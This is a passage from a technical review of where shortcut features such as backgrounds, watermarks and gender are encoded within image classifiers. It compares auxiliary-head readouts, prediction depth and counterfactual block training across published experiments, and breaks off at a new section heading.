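Deng and colleagues devised a test that would suit the sieve, though they did not include it in their experiments. They froze networks trained with six methods on CelebA and fitted a new last layer to each, using the original biased training data. If a method had removed gender from the features, the new layer could not use it. Worst-group accuracy was between 36.5% and 45.4% for all six. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% with its own last layer to 40.7% with the new one. Adding a penalty that pulled together the average features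 of men and women with the same hair colour raised this to 64.1%, but the penalty requires gender labels.

After 30 more epochs of standard training, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped to 42.6%, close to the starting figure for standard training. Running the same test on the sieve would show whether its erasures last once the forgetting steps stop or the early blocks relearn the shortcut.

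## Rival explanations of the early errors, and the size of the heads

The claim that networks extract shortcuts early and with little computation rests largely on the finding that heads on early layers are confidently wrong about examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. This finding supports the claim only if three other things are true. The head must be using the shortcut, not just favouring the more common class. It must do little computation of its own. The network's output must also depend on the information the head uses, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use.

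Tiwari and Shenoy don't treat these links as certain. They warn against assuming a one-to-one correspondence among four distinctions: simple or complex, spurious or accurate, early-layer or late-layer, and learned early or learned late. In their 2024 summary, they call the idea that early features are more prone to simplicity bias their "primary hypothesis".

### Counting the blocks

A readout from an early layer can still require a lot of computation, because the head may add many blocks of its own. The table adds the blocks in each head to the blocks beneath it. For comparison, the whole ResNet-18 has eight blocks.

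| Head | Blocks beneath | Blocks in head | Total behind the readout | Network blocks above | Arithmetic, as a share of the whole network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic, linear head after first stage | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 32% |
| DEDIER, Waterbirds and CelebA | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 45% |
| Sieve, NICO | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 57% |
| Sieve, CelebA | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Sieve, BAR tuned on test images | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 80% |
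| Sieve, BAR tuned on training images | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 106% |
| Sieve, ImageNet-9 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 128% |

The last column follows from the standard ResNet-18 design. For an image 224 pixels wide, the initial convolution takes 0.12 billion multiplications, the first stage 0.46 billion and each later stage 0.41 billion, for a total of 1.8 billion. An extra block adds about 0.23 billion multiplications at any stage, because the grid shrinks as the number of values at each position grows. The calculation assumes that a head keeps the width and grid of the layer it reads. If the head shrinks the grid as the next stage would, the shares fall by up to about six percentage points.

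The count also depends on what Tiwari and Shenoy mean by a head's depth. They write that their heads copy the structure of ResNet's basic block "with varying depth", which most naturally means a varying number of blocks. Their search range supports this reading because it includes odd numbers. A basic block has two convolutional layers, so a count of layers would always be even. If the numbers did count layers, the ImageNet-9 readout would still have eight blocks behind it, as many as the whole network.

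Only the diagnostic's linear heads on early layers and DEDIER's one-block heads are clearly shallow. The sieve's search included a one-block head on every dataset but never selected it. On ImageNet-9, and on BAR with validation images from the training set, the readout takes at least as much computation as the network's own output. The sieve's success in those cases is therefore not evidence that the shortcut takes little computation. It also isn't evidence that the network computes the shortcut early, because a deep enough head can compute a feature from any layer that preserves the image, or from the raw pixels.

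ImageNet-9 also fits poorly with the idea that the sieve's head is weaker than the blocks above it. The head there has four blocks, and only two blocks of the network lie above it, so its size gives no reason to expect it to miss what the later blocks can use. The head may still be weaker in practice, since it presumably starts from random weights while the later blocks are pretrained.

Tiwari and colleagues don't specify whether the diagnostic's linear heads average each value over the grid first, as the network does before its own last layer. If they do, a head after the first stage has 64 inputs and one after the last stage has 512, so some of the difference in their errors could come from the number of inputs. Averaging also favours whatever fills most of the picture, which in Waterbirds is often the background.

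If the heads instead use the whole grid, the head after the first stage has about 200,000 inputs and 4,795 training images. With enough training, it could fit every label, including those of the conflicting examples. Its errors would then depend on how long it was trained and whether Tiwari and colleagues tested it on new images.

### Reading the background or guessing the common class

About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds. A head that learned nothing from the images would predict "landbird" every time and misclassify every waterbird on land, with a margin of 0.54. The table compares this head with one that uses only the background.

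| Head | Errors | All 240 conflicting images: recall / precision | 56 waterbirds on land: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 240 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 23% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 1,113 | 23% / 5% | 100% / 5% |
| Early readouts, as reported | not reported | near 100% / 10–20%, if this is the "worst group" | near 100% / 10–20%, if this is the "worst group" |

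If "worst group" means all 240 conflicting images, near-perfect recall rules out the guessing head, which classifies 184 of them (the landbirds on water) correctly. But the reported precision would then imply more errors than the guessing head makes. The recall and precision might come from different heads, since the recall belongs to the one-epoch diagnostic and the precision appears in the description of DEDIER's weights.

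The precision makes more sense if "worst group" means the 56 waterbirds on land. It then implies between 280 and 560 errors, more than the background head makes and far fewer than the guessing head. Tiwari and colleagues give landbirds on water as their example of a worst group, but their table mistakenly uses that name for these 56 images. But recall on this group can't distinguish the two heads, because both misclassify all 56. A head that leaned towards "landbird" and picked up a little about the bird could produce the same figures.

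DEDIER's weights are more informative, at least about its one-block head. Correct answers have a weight of 1 and errors typically have one of about 49, so a group's mean weight gives a rough estimate of its error rate. By this estimate, the head misclassified nearly all the waterbirds on land, 80% of the landbirds on water, 20% of the waterbirds on water and 5% of the landbirds on land.

The head predicted "waterbird" for about 80% of the pictures with water, whichever bird they showed, and for at most 5% of those with land. A head that always predicted the common class would never predict "waterbird". This head was clearly using the background, and after three blocks of computation it seems to have used almost no information about the bird.

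On CelebA, by contrast, a head that used only gender and a head that had learned nothing would both misclassify the 15% of training faces that are blond, so only their margins can distinguish them. The head that had learned nothing would have a margin of 0.70 on every error. The diagnostic found larger margins on conflicting examples, which suggests that the heads picked up some information about gender.

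But DEDIER's one-block head on CelebA did better than either. Its mean weights imply errors on about 7% of the training faces, or 11% if its typical margin was only 0.1. It misclassified roughly a quarter of the blond women and 60 to 75% of the blond men. No head that used gender alone could produce these error rates, so hair colour must also be readable after three blocks, and the early readout here reflects both the shortcut and the core feature.

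### Where the bird becomes readable

In the diagnostic, errors on conflicting images fall towards the end of the network. This may only show where the core feature becomes decodable, rather than where the shortcut is encoded. If a linear head can decode the background at every depth, its errors will fall once the layers also contain a usable description of the bird.

The Waterbirds estimate supports both halves of this explanation. The head makes so many errors on landbirds over water that the background must be readable early, and it uses the bird so little that the bird must be nearly unreadable. So the background takes little computation to detect on this dataset. The fall in errors with depth adds no further evidence about the background itself. Getting such evidence would require fitting a head at each layer to predict the background instead of the bird.

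### What was there before training

The starting weights matter because the diagnostic allowed only one epoch of training. The sieve's real-image experiments began with ImageNet weights. Tiwari and colleagues don't state whether their ResNet-18 was pretrained, but it probably was, because DEDIER reached about 90% accuracy on every group of birds after training on only 4,795 images. That would be remarkable for a network with random starting weights.

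If the network started from pretrained weights, one pass through Waterbirds would change the early layers little, since it makes only 150 weight updates at 32 images per batch. The readouts would then mostly measure what each layer had learned from ImageNet. This would also explain why the last layer did so much better after a single epoch. Izmailov and colleagues found, by refitting the last layer, that ImageNet features are enough to classify most of the birds.

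Starting from random weights would not remove the difficulty. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and from an untrained ResNet-50. A head on such a network might well learn to recognise blue water before the network itself had been trained.

One control is to fit the same heads before training the network on Waterbirds. If these heads made the same confident errors, that would strengthen the claim that the shortcut takes little computation, because the heads could read it from weights that had never adapted to it. But it would weaken the claim that early errors reveal what the network depends on, because a network not yet trained on Waterbirds labels can't have learned to predict them from the background.

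### Learned first or computed first

Testing after one epoch also mixes two meanings of "early", because a feature can appear in layers near the input or early in training. If the network hadn't had time to learn about birds, the core feature would be missing for reasons unrelated to depth.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tried to separate learning order from complexity. They trained small networks with two outputs on lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy output copied one entry, and the hard one indicated whether four other entries had an odd sum. The networks learned both tasks perfectly. But according to the account of these experiments in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation between examples in the last hidden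 layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close, so learning order explained only part of it. Another part came from the number of ways a network can encode a hard feature. Once the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant entries, not just whether their sum was odd, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first.

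The image experiments by Lampinen and colleagues are another reason not to equate the two kinds of early. They trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object through separate outputs. The networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In the final pooling layer, networks without residual connections also represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly. When the images contained three objects and each label had only two values, ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. How quickly a ResNet learns a feature is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it represents that feature.

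Lack of training time can't fully explain the early head's errors on the conflicting groups, because those groups kept the highest error rates at that head throughout the full DEDIER run. However, the student in that run was learning from a debiased teacher, so the run doesn't show what happens to the readouts during long standard training.

### Readable but not used

The hardest inference to justify is that the network uses what a head can read. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) call a pattern of activity a representation only if researchers can decode the information reliably and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The early readouts meet only the first condition.

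Hermann and Lampinen provide direct evidence that the first condition isn't enough. They trained networks to classify one feature, such as shape, on images whose other features were unrelated to the label. Training made the irrelevant features harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

The 2024 experiments give an example of the second condition being met. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference in the last hidden layer's activity between when the feature was present and when it was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about the chosen feature on every example and did not change its answers about the other feature, except after extremely large changes to the hard feature. Flipping the answer about the hard feature also took a smaller change, although that feature accounted for far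 less of the variation. A feature can therefore fully determine an output even when it is weakly represented.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles training an auxiliary head. They took networks that computed both features correctly and trained new classifiers on the hidden layer, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one, even though the hard feature was present and the original network used it.

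An auxiliary head is such a new classifier. Its training labels agree with the shortcut in 95% of the Waterbirds images, so it is likely to rely on the background if that is the most strongly represented feature in its layer. Its confident errors then reflect the layer and the head's own simplicity bias, and may be poor evidence about the finished network.

This concern extends beyond toy data. DEDIER's student ended with similar error rates on all four groups, but its early head still had its highest error rates on the conflicting ones. Deng and colleagues saw something similar with a new last layer trained on biased CelebA data, which did badly even on features learned with Group DRO. A readout can therefore be biased at any depth, even when the network's own output is much less biased.

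### What erasing a feature can prove

Erasing a feature changes the network, so it could provide the causal evidence that decoding can't. If a network relies on a feature in its early blocks, removing the feature there should change its answers. The feature sieve does change the answers, and in the Colour-MNIST tests it changed which feature the network used. This is evidence that the information was affecting the output.

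Erasing information in early layers will weaken a shortcut feature even if the network only assembles it later, because everything that reaches the later blocks has passed through the early ones. The effect of early erasure is therefore not evidence of where the shortcut is located. Painting over the water in every picture would also stop a network from using the background, but it wouldn't show that the network computes backgrounds in its pixels. A claim about location requires showing that the same erasure works better in early layers than in late ones.

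Tiwari and Shenoy don't report that comparison. They allowed heads only at the ends of the first three stages and give results only for the position that did best in validation. The natural control would be to put the head at the end of the fourth stage. If erasing features there worked just as well, the early layers would have no special role.

The sieve paper's own decodability results for CelebA raise a related doubt. Under standard training, gender was easier to decode than hair colour, and the sieve reversed this. But the forgetting loss changes only the blocks beneath the head, and gender became less decodable mainly in the upper layers. Perhaps the early blocks kept much of the gender information in a form that the later blocks no longer passed on. The sieve would then change how the network uses early features, much as DEDIER seems to, and "erasing" would be the wrong description.

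A second missing control is one for the effect of disruption in general. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) argues that alternating between forgetting and relearning can improve networks, because forgetting removes undesirable information and relearning strengthens the features that stay useful under different conditions. One such method resets the last few layers, at the opposite end of the network from the sieve. The sieve also alternates between forgetting and relearning, so some of its gains could come from the repeated disruption. This possibility is most relevant on ImageNet-9 and on BAR tuned with training images, where validation gave no direct reason to erase the shortcut.

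One could test this by training the head on shuffled labels, then applying the forgetting loss with the loss weight adjusted so that the early blocks change as much as they do under the sieve. Another version would push those blocks in random directions. If either did nearly as well as the sieve, the benefit would not depend on finding the shortcut. If both failed, the case for the sieve's explanation would be much stronger, because the benefit would have to depend on the information the head had learned to read.

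Erasure should also be specific. The interventions in Lampinen and colleagues' small network could switch one answer and preserve the other, but the forgetting loss targets everything the head uses to predict the label. On CIFAR-MNIST, the sieve stopped the network from relying on the digit but didn't give it much ability to recognise vehicles. When reliance on the shortcut falls, the result is easier to interpret if performance on the core feature stays the same or improves.

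One experiment on a language model does compare early and late erasure. It uses *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies where the task is to predict a person's profession and gender can act as a shortcut. Earlier researchers removed 55 gender-related features from various parts of a model and got a worst-group accuracy of 76%. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing only the 10 features immediately after the embedding, the step that turns each piece of text into numbers, still gave 72.3%. Removing only the features from later parts of the model gave 58.5%.

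That is good evidence for an early shortcut in this model. The shortcut seems to appear early because single words reveal a person's gender. Deleting pronouns and titles from the training text was enough to produce an unbiased classifier. Image classifiers have no equivalent of a pronoun for a lake or a forest, so we can't assume the result holds for Waterbirds. But researchers could use the same design there, erasing the background after the first stage in one network and after the last in another, then comparing the networks' accuracy on ducks in forests.

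## Other measurements of where shortcuts are decided

Two other methods locate shortcuts without training a head to predict the label. The first measures prediction depth, the earliest layer from which a nearest-neighbour readout keeps giving the network's final answer. For simple marks and backgrounds, this is often within the first few layers. The second, counterfactual training, trains some blocks of a network on data with the shortcut and others on data without it, then compares the errors. It locates watermarks and backgrounds deeper and across more blocks, and gender in CelebA deepest of all.

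### The layer where an answer settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth as a measure of how much of a network an image needs. They record each layer's output for all the training images. For any image, they then find the 30 training images with the most similar outputs at that layer and take the most common label among them as the layer's prediction. In ResNet-18 they do this for the raw image, near the initial convolution, after each of the eight blocks and at the final output. If $f_l(x)$ is the prediction at layer $l$ and $f_N(x)$ is the network's own answer, the prediction depth is

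$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\, l : f_i(x) = f_N(x) \text{ for every } i \ge l \,\}.$$

Suppose a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds classifies three images. The table shows how many of each image's 30 nearest neighbours are waterbirds at every second block. The figures are invented.

| Readout from | Gull over the sea | Duck in a forest, classified correctly | Duck in a forest, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
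| Raw image | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Block 2 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Block 4 | 27 | 11 | 8 |
| Block 6 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Block 8 | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Network's answer | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Prediction depth | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The misclassified duck has a depth of 0 because its neighbours are mostly landbirds at every layer and the network also classifies it as a landbird. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so a low depth means only that the network's answer settled early, whether or not it was correct.

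Baldock and colleagues found real cases like this in CIFAR-10. In their ResNet-18 models, the prediction for birds in flight against a blue background tended to be "airplane" from the early layers. When such images were in the training set with their true labels, the prediction changed to "bird" only in late layers. The pattern was similar in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, after training with 40% of the labels randomised. Its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images with their original classes, and only later layers switched to the memorised labels. A duck in a forest could plausibly be processed the same way during training, as a landbird in the early layers and a memorised exception in the late ones.

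On CIFAR-10 test images, Baldock and colleagues also measured a correlation of −0.70 between an image's depth in VGG-16 and the gap between its two highest class scores, so the network tended to be more confident about images with low depths. Networks also learned images with low depths earlier in training. Both results are consistent with early readouts giving confident answers after little training.

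But depth depends on how the network trains as well as on the image. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer with a loss that gives no reward for confidence, using very small, smooth weight updates. This network separated its training images only in the latest layers, while a network trained the ordinary way on the same images separated them in much earlier layers. The first network was also less accurate (69.5% compared with 87.6%). A low depth therefore doesn't directly measure how much computation a feature needs.

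### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to work out which shortcuts a network will rely on. They call a shortcut harmful if it makes the label easier to predict for a given network. Writing $\Psi(X, y)$ for the difficulty of predicting label $y$ from image $X$, a shortcut $s$ is harmful when

$$\Psi(X, y) < \Psi(X, y \mid \mathrm{do}(s)),$$

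where $\mathrm{do}(s)$ means setting the shortcut independently of the label. Any other shortcut is benign. For example, if every even number in the training data came with a composite number in the corner and every odd one with a prime, a network would probably ignore the corner, because telling primes from composites is harder than recognising even digits.

Under this definition, whether a feature is benign also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch sits in one bottom corner for even digits and in the other for odd digits. A fully connected network learns to use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the image separately and discards their positions can't, so the patch is benign for that network.

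To test the idea, they stacked two small images into one, as in CIFAR-MNIST, and trained ResNet-18 on six combinations. The top half was the shortcut and the bottom half was the core feature, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. Every network scored at least 98.9% on intact images. They then tested the networks with the top half blacked out.

| Shortcut (mean depth) | Core feature (mean depth) | Accuracy with only the core feature |
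|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% ±0.30 |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% ±2.96 |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% ±1.08 |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% ±2.64 |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% ±0.66 |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% ±20.03 |

Accuracy stayed above 98% when the shortcut was harder than the core feature, but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when digits were the shortcut and clothing or characters were the core feature. The shortcut was perfectly correlated with the label in every case, so the strength of the correlation can't explain the difference.

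The white patch is a partial exception. It is easier than the digits, but accuracy averaged 69% and varied greatly over the four runs. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in depth, about one layer, and report that networks with different starting weights chose different features. Their explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the result. Another limitation is that the depths for the characters match measurements on VGG-16, not on the ResNet-18 that learned the composites. The ranking probably carries over, since Baldock and colleagues found that the two kinds of network largely agree on which images are deep.

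These experiments compare the difficulty of two features. The harmful feature doesn't have to be easy in absolute terms, which matters for real medical images.

### White patches, scanners and chest drains

Murali and colleagues next added a white patch to every image in KMNIST, a dataset of ten handwritten Japanese characters, placing it in a different position for each character. In VGG-16, the mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches scored about 8% on the original images, where guessing would get 10%, so it had learned essentially nothing but the patch. A network trained without patches scored about 98% on the same images.

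This is the clearest support for the claim that aligned examples settle early. Every training image was aligned, the readout reached its final prediction after about one layer, and the test on unpatched images confirmed that the network was using the patch.

Medical images gave similar but messier results. Murali and colleagues trained the 121-layer network DenseNet-121 to detect COVID-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays. In each task, nearly all of the diseased and healthy images came from different collections, so marks left by the source could predict the diagnosis. The predictions for many images settled within the first four layers. Heat maps for the fourth layer highlighted areas outside the lungs, which is suspicious because both diseases mainly affect the lungs.

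For collapsed lungs, the shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. With the same healthy patients in both datasets, the mean depth was 53.4 when all the diseased patients had drains and 75.3 when none did. A DenseNet-121 trained on the full collection was also much better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who already had drains. Its AUC, the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one, was 0.94 for these patients and 0.74 for those without drains.

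The drains had a mean depth of 53, nearly halfway through the network, so they can hardly be called an early feature. They weren't easy to detect either. When Murali and colleagues trained a small network with one convolutional layer to find drains, its AUC was only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The drain is still a harmful shortcut because a collapsed lung is even harder to recognise. Comparing treated with untreated patients also doesn't isolate the effect of the drain, since their lungs may look different too. The white patch avoided this problem because the characters underneath it were identical.

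Over the full collection, depths clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88, a pattern that the averages obscure. The clusters at layers 4 and 40 were present after the first epoch and hardly changed afterwards, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. So on this dataset, the network first learned the answers that settled near the input.

### What an early answer can hide

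Nearest-neighbour readouts share a weakness with auxiliary heads, because both depend on training labels that the shortcut predicts. In the early layers, the neighbours of a gull over the sea are other seascapes. Most of those show waterbirds, so the readout gives "waterbird" from the start. If the network later recognises the gull itself, its final answer is also "waterbird", and the image gets a low prediction depth even though the network never used the sea.

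An experiment by Murali and colleagues probably contains many such cases. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of cows and birds, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the birds on water. Many training images settled at the first layer. But the network still scored 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped, where a network that used only the background would be wrong nearly every time. It must often have used the animal, even though the early readouts already gave the right answer from the background.

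After the backgrounds were balanced, the depths moved towards later layers and accuracy on the same kind of test rose to 80.2%. The network had clearly become less dependent on backgrounds, but some of the change in depth comes from the readout itself, because neighbours with grass backgrounds no longer tend to share a label.

A fairer comparison uses the same test images for both networks. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and Tsaftaris added artificial shortcuts, such as small red squares and faint curved lines, to one class of training images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) says they also trained a network on data without shortcuts, then compared the two networks' mean depths on a test set where the shortcut was equally common in both classes. Boland and colleagues report that visually complex shortcuts appeared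 at different depths from simple ones, and that a shortcut's complexity was related to how heavily the network relied on it. Their method needs a dataset without the shortcut, and they tested it only on artificial marks.

### Training some blocks without the shortcut

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how each part of a network contributes to errors instead of reading out labels. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it almost always does. To make the skewed version, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with images whose shortcut matches the label. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 0.4% of training images with a shortcut that conflicts with the label, compared with 5% in the usual dataset.

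They then trained pairs of networks that share some of their blocks. Suppose the first three stages of a ResNet-18 are to learn from clean data and the rest from skewed data:

1. Start two identical networks.
2. Update the first network on a batch of clean images.
3. Update the late blocks of the second network on the skewed version of the same batch.
4. Copy the early blocks of the first network into the second, and repeat.

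The late blocks in the second network therefore learn to use the shortcut, if they can, on top of early blocks whose training never favoured it. Training all the blocks together lets the late ones adapt gradually, as they would in an ordinary network. Swapping the two datasets gives the opposite combination, with skewed early blocks and clean late ones.

Let $E_C$ and $E_S$ be the error rates of a fully clean and a fully skewed network on clean test images. Let $E_{CS}(i)$ be the error rate when the first $i$ blocks learn from clean data and the others from skewed data, and $E_{SC}(i)$ the rate for the reverse. Then

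$$\text{encoding}(i) = \frac{E_S - E_{CS}(i)}{E_S - E_C}, \qquad \text{forgetting}(i) = \frac{E_{SC}(i) - E_C}{E_S - E_C}.$$

Encoding is the share of the extra errors that disappears when the first $i$ blocks learn without the shortcut. Forgetting is the share that remains when those blocks learn with the shortcut but the rest of the network learns without it, so it measures how much core information the first $i$ blocks have lost.

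On Waterbirds, for example, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The published shares imply that the error rate is about 7.8% when everything through the third stage is clean. That removes 10.4 of the 16.1 percentage points that skewed training added, so encoding up to that depth is about 65%. A single stage's share is the increase in encoding when that stage is added to the clean part.

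### Where the damage arises

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsoy and Konstantinov used CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit blended into the upper left corner as a watermark. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer whose layers they divided into four equal groups. Both networks started from ImageNet weights. Negative shares are mostly noise.

| Share of encoding in | ResNet-18: watermark | ResNet-18: background | ResNet-18: gender | DeiT-Ti: watermark | DeiT-Ti: background | DeiT-Ti: gender |
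|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial layer | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Stage or group 1 | 10.5% | 11.7% | −3.2% | 40.3% | 19.1% | 5.1% |
| Stage or group 2 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 9.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 8.7% |
| Stage or group 3 | 45.6% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 15.1% | 24.6% | 18.5% |
| Stage or group 4 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 64.5% | 4.3% | 25.0% | 58.9% |
| Final linear layer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
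| *Share of forgetting in the final layer* | 76.1% | 67.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 84.7% |

Of the three shortcuts, the watermark is encoded earliest, the background gradually over most of the network, and gender late. In ResNet-18, 85% of the watermark's encoding has developed by the end of the third stage, compared with 65% for the background and 30% for gender. The watermark and the background have nearly equal percentages at the end of the second stage, so the difference between them comes from the third.

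Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode shortcuts while deep layers mostly forget core features. Their figures show that encoding happens before forgetting, but they give weaker support for placing it in shallow layers. They tested four networks on each of the three shortcuts, and in ten of the twelve cases most of the encoding arose in the second half of the network. Both exceptions were in DeiT-Ti, where the first half accounted for 81% of the watermark's encoding and just over 50% of the background's. In convolutional networks, encoding mostly happens in the middle and late stages.

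Some of these results change when training starts from random weights. In ResNet-18, the layers through the second stage then accounted for 46% of the background's encoding, up from 37%, and 18% of the watermark's, down from 39%. Gender was still encoded late, with 58.5% in the fourth stage. Whether the watermark or the background is encoded earlier therefore depends on the starting weights, but the late encoding of gender doesn't seem to.

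The shares in the table also depend on making the stages clean in order, starting from the input. Tsoy and Konstantinov ran a separate experiment in which only one stage learned from clean data in each run, and the rest learned from skewed data. On CelebA, a clean fourth stage alone removed 12% of a ResNet-18's extra errors, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. The 64.5% in the table is what the fourth stage adds when all the earlier stages are already clean. The gender shortcut is therefore not confined to the last stage and cannot be removed by changing that stage alone.

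The same experiment gave the opposite discrepancy for the watermark. Cleaning the fourth stage alone removed 66% of the extra errors, but cleaning it after the earlier stages removed only a further 15.7%. Cleaning either the early or the late part prevented much of the damage. The single-stage shares add up to about 144%, so they can't all be separate contributions.

Even so, the measurements have some practical value. Tsoy and Konstantinov changed the learning rate of one or two blocks at a time and recorded how much of the shortcut's damage this prevented. A regression on the encoding and forgetting shares and a few basic controls explained 54% of the variation when learning rates were lowered and 36% when they were raised. The shares did not help predict the effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

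### Forgetting in the final layer

Across all four networks and three datasets, between 67% and 88% of forgetting arose in the final linear layer. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, this means the error rate would be about 7.5% if the final layer learned from clean data and all earlier layers learned from skewed data. The error rate was 18.2% when the final layer learned from skewed data.

The features still contain most of what a clean final layer needs to recognise the bird, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for this part of the damage. Kirichenko and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the features by refitting the last layer after training. The remaining third is closer to real forgetting. On Waterbirds, 28.6% of the damage arose in the fourth stage, so learning with the shortcut made the bird features there somewhat worse.

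The final layer contributed almost nothing to encoding. A linear layer trained on skewed data made few extra errors if its features came from clean training. Deng and colleagues trained new last layers on biased CelebA data, and these did much worse, probably because the networks beneath them had also learned from biased images, so gender was still easy to read from the features.

### Why the two methods disagree about depth

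The white patch settles the answer after one layer, while the watermark is encoded mainly in the third stage, partly because the tasks differ. The patch's position alone reveals the class, whereas the watermarks are all in the same corner, so the network has to recognise the digit. After resizing, the digit is about 70 pixels wide. At the end of ResNet-18's first stage, a single position depends on a region of the image too small to contain the digit, but by the end of the second stage the region is large enough, so it makes sense that most of the encoding comes after the first stage.

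The readout also affects which marks show up in early layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* finds that faint noise spread over an image makes a biased network overconfident in its earliest layers, while small local marks do so only in later ones. The readout heads in that paper average each value over all positions, which dilutes a small mark and discards its location. The nearest-neighbour readout that Murali and colleagues used on KMNIST keeps the positions, so a patch can dominate the comparison from the first layer.

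More fundamentally, encoding measures how much the skewed data changed a block, not whether the block carries the shortcut. If the early blocks also carry information about water after clean training, replacing skewed blocks with clean ones makes no difference, and their encoding share is close to zero. ImageNet pretraining makes this likely, since the network already responds to colours and textures. When ResNet-18 started from random weights, the initial convolution's share on Waterbirds rose from 6.7% to 17.2%, as expected if it had to learn those responses. The watermark result moved in the opposite direction, so pretraining can't be the full explanation.

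Watermark experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov show directly that clean blocks can still carry a shortcut. The researchers tested their mixed networks on photographs whose watermark always matched the label, so a network that uses the watermark makes fewer mistakes on them.

| Part of ResNet-18 trained on clean data | Error when the watermark always matches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Up to the end of stage 2 | 0.4% |
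| Up to the end of stage 3 | 1.3% |
| Up to the end of stage 4 | 4.2% |
| Everything | 4.2% |

With two clean stages, the later blocks could use the digit watermark almost perfectly, and with three they still could to a large extent. With four, the final layer could not use it at all. Information about the watermark therefore survived through most of the clean network, although it had never been useful in training. Learning from clean data seems to filter it out mainly in the fourth stage.

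Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) found related evidence in audio. In *SpurAudio*, they mixed target sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. They gave a classifier five labelled clips per class and tested it on new clips whose backgrounds either matched the labelled ones or didn't. With features from the first residual block of a ResNet-12, accuracy was 5 to 8 points higher when the backgrounds matched. At the network's output, the difference was about 10 points for most comparable classifiers. With one labelled clip per class, the first-block difference was at most 2.8 points and in one case almost zero. The background is therefore readable from the first block, but the experiment doesn't show where the network itself decides, because a separate classifier built from the labelled clips gives the answers.

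### How an early head can flag blond men

Gender may affect the network's errors mainly through the late stages even though early heads on CelebA are confidently wrong about blond men. A head can make those errors from rough clues, without a well-developed gender feature, when the training counts are as lopsided as they are in CelebA.

Suppose an early layer contains two weak clues. One is a light patch near the top of the image, which is five times as likely if the person is blond. The other is a rough sign of gender, such as the outline of short hair, which is five times as likely for a man. If the clues are independent, the dataset's counts give the following probabilities for people who show their group's typical clues.

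| Person | Probability of "blond" | Head's answer | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 58% | blond | 0.15 |
| Blond man | 27% | not blond | 0.46 |

The evidence about hair colour is equally strong in both rows. The head misclassifies the man because so few of the men in the training data are blond, and its margin is three times as large for him as for the woman. A full network could combine many more clues in its later stages, so this early error is compatible with gender reducing accuracy mostly in those stages.

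Tsoy and Konstantinov's skewed version of CelebA would better test which features early heads use. Nearly all the women in it are blond and nearly all the men are not, so both non-blond women and blond men conflict with the shortcut. A head that was only biased towards predicting "not blond" would classify the non-blond women correctly. If an early head misclassified both groups, it would have to be using information about gender.

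## Cases where shallow readouts are less biased

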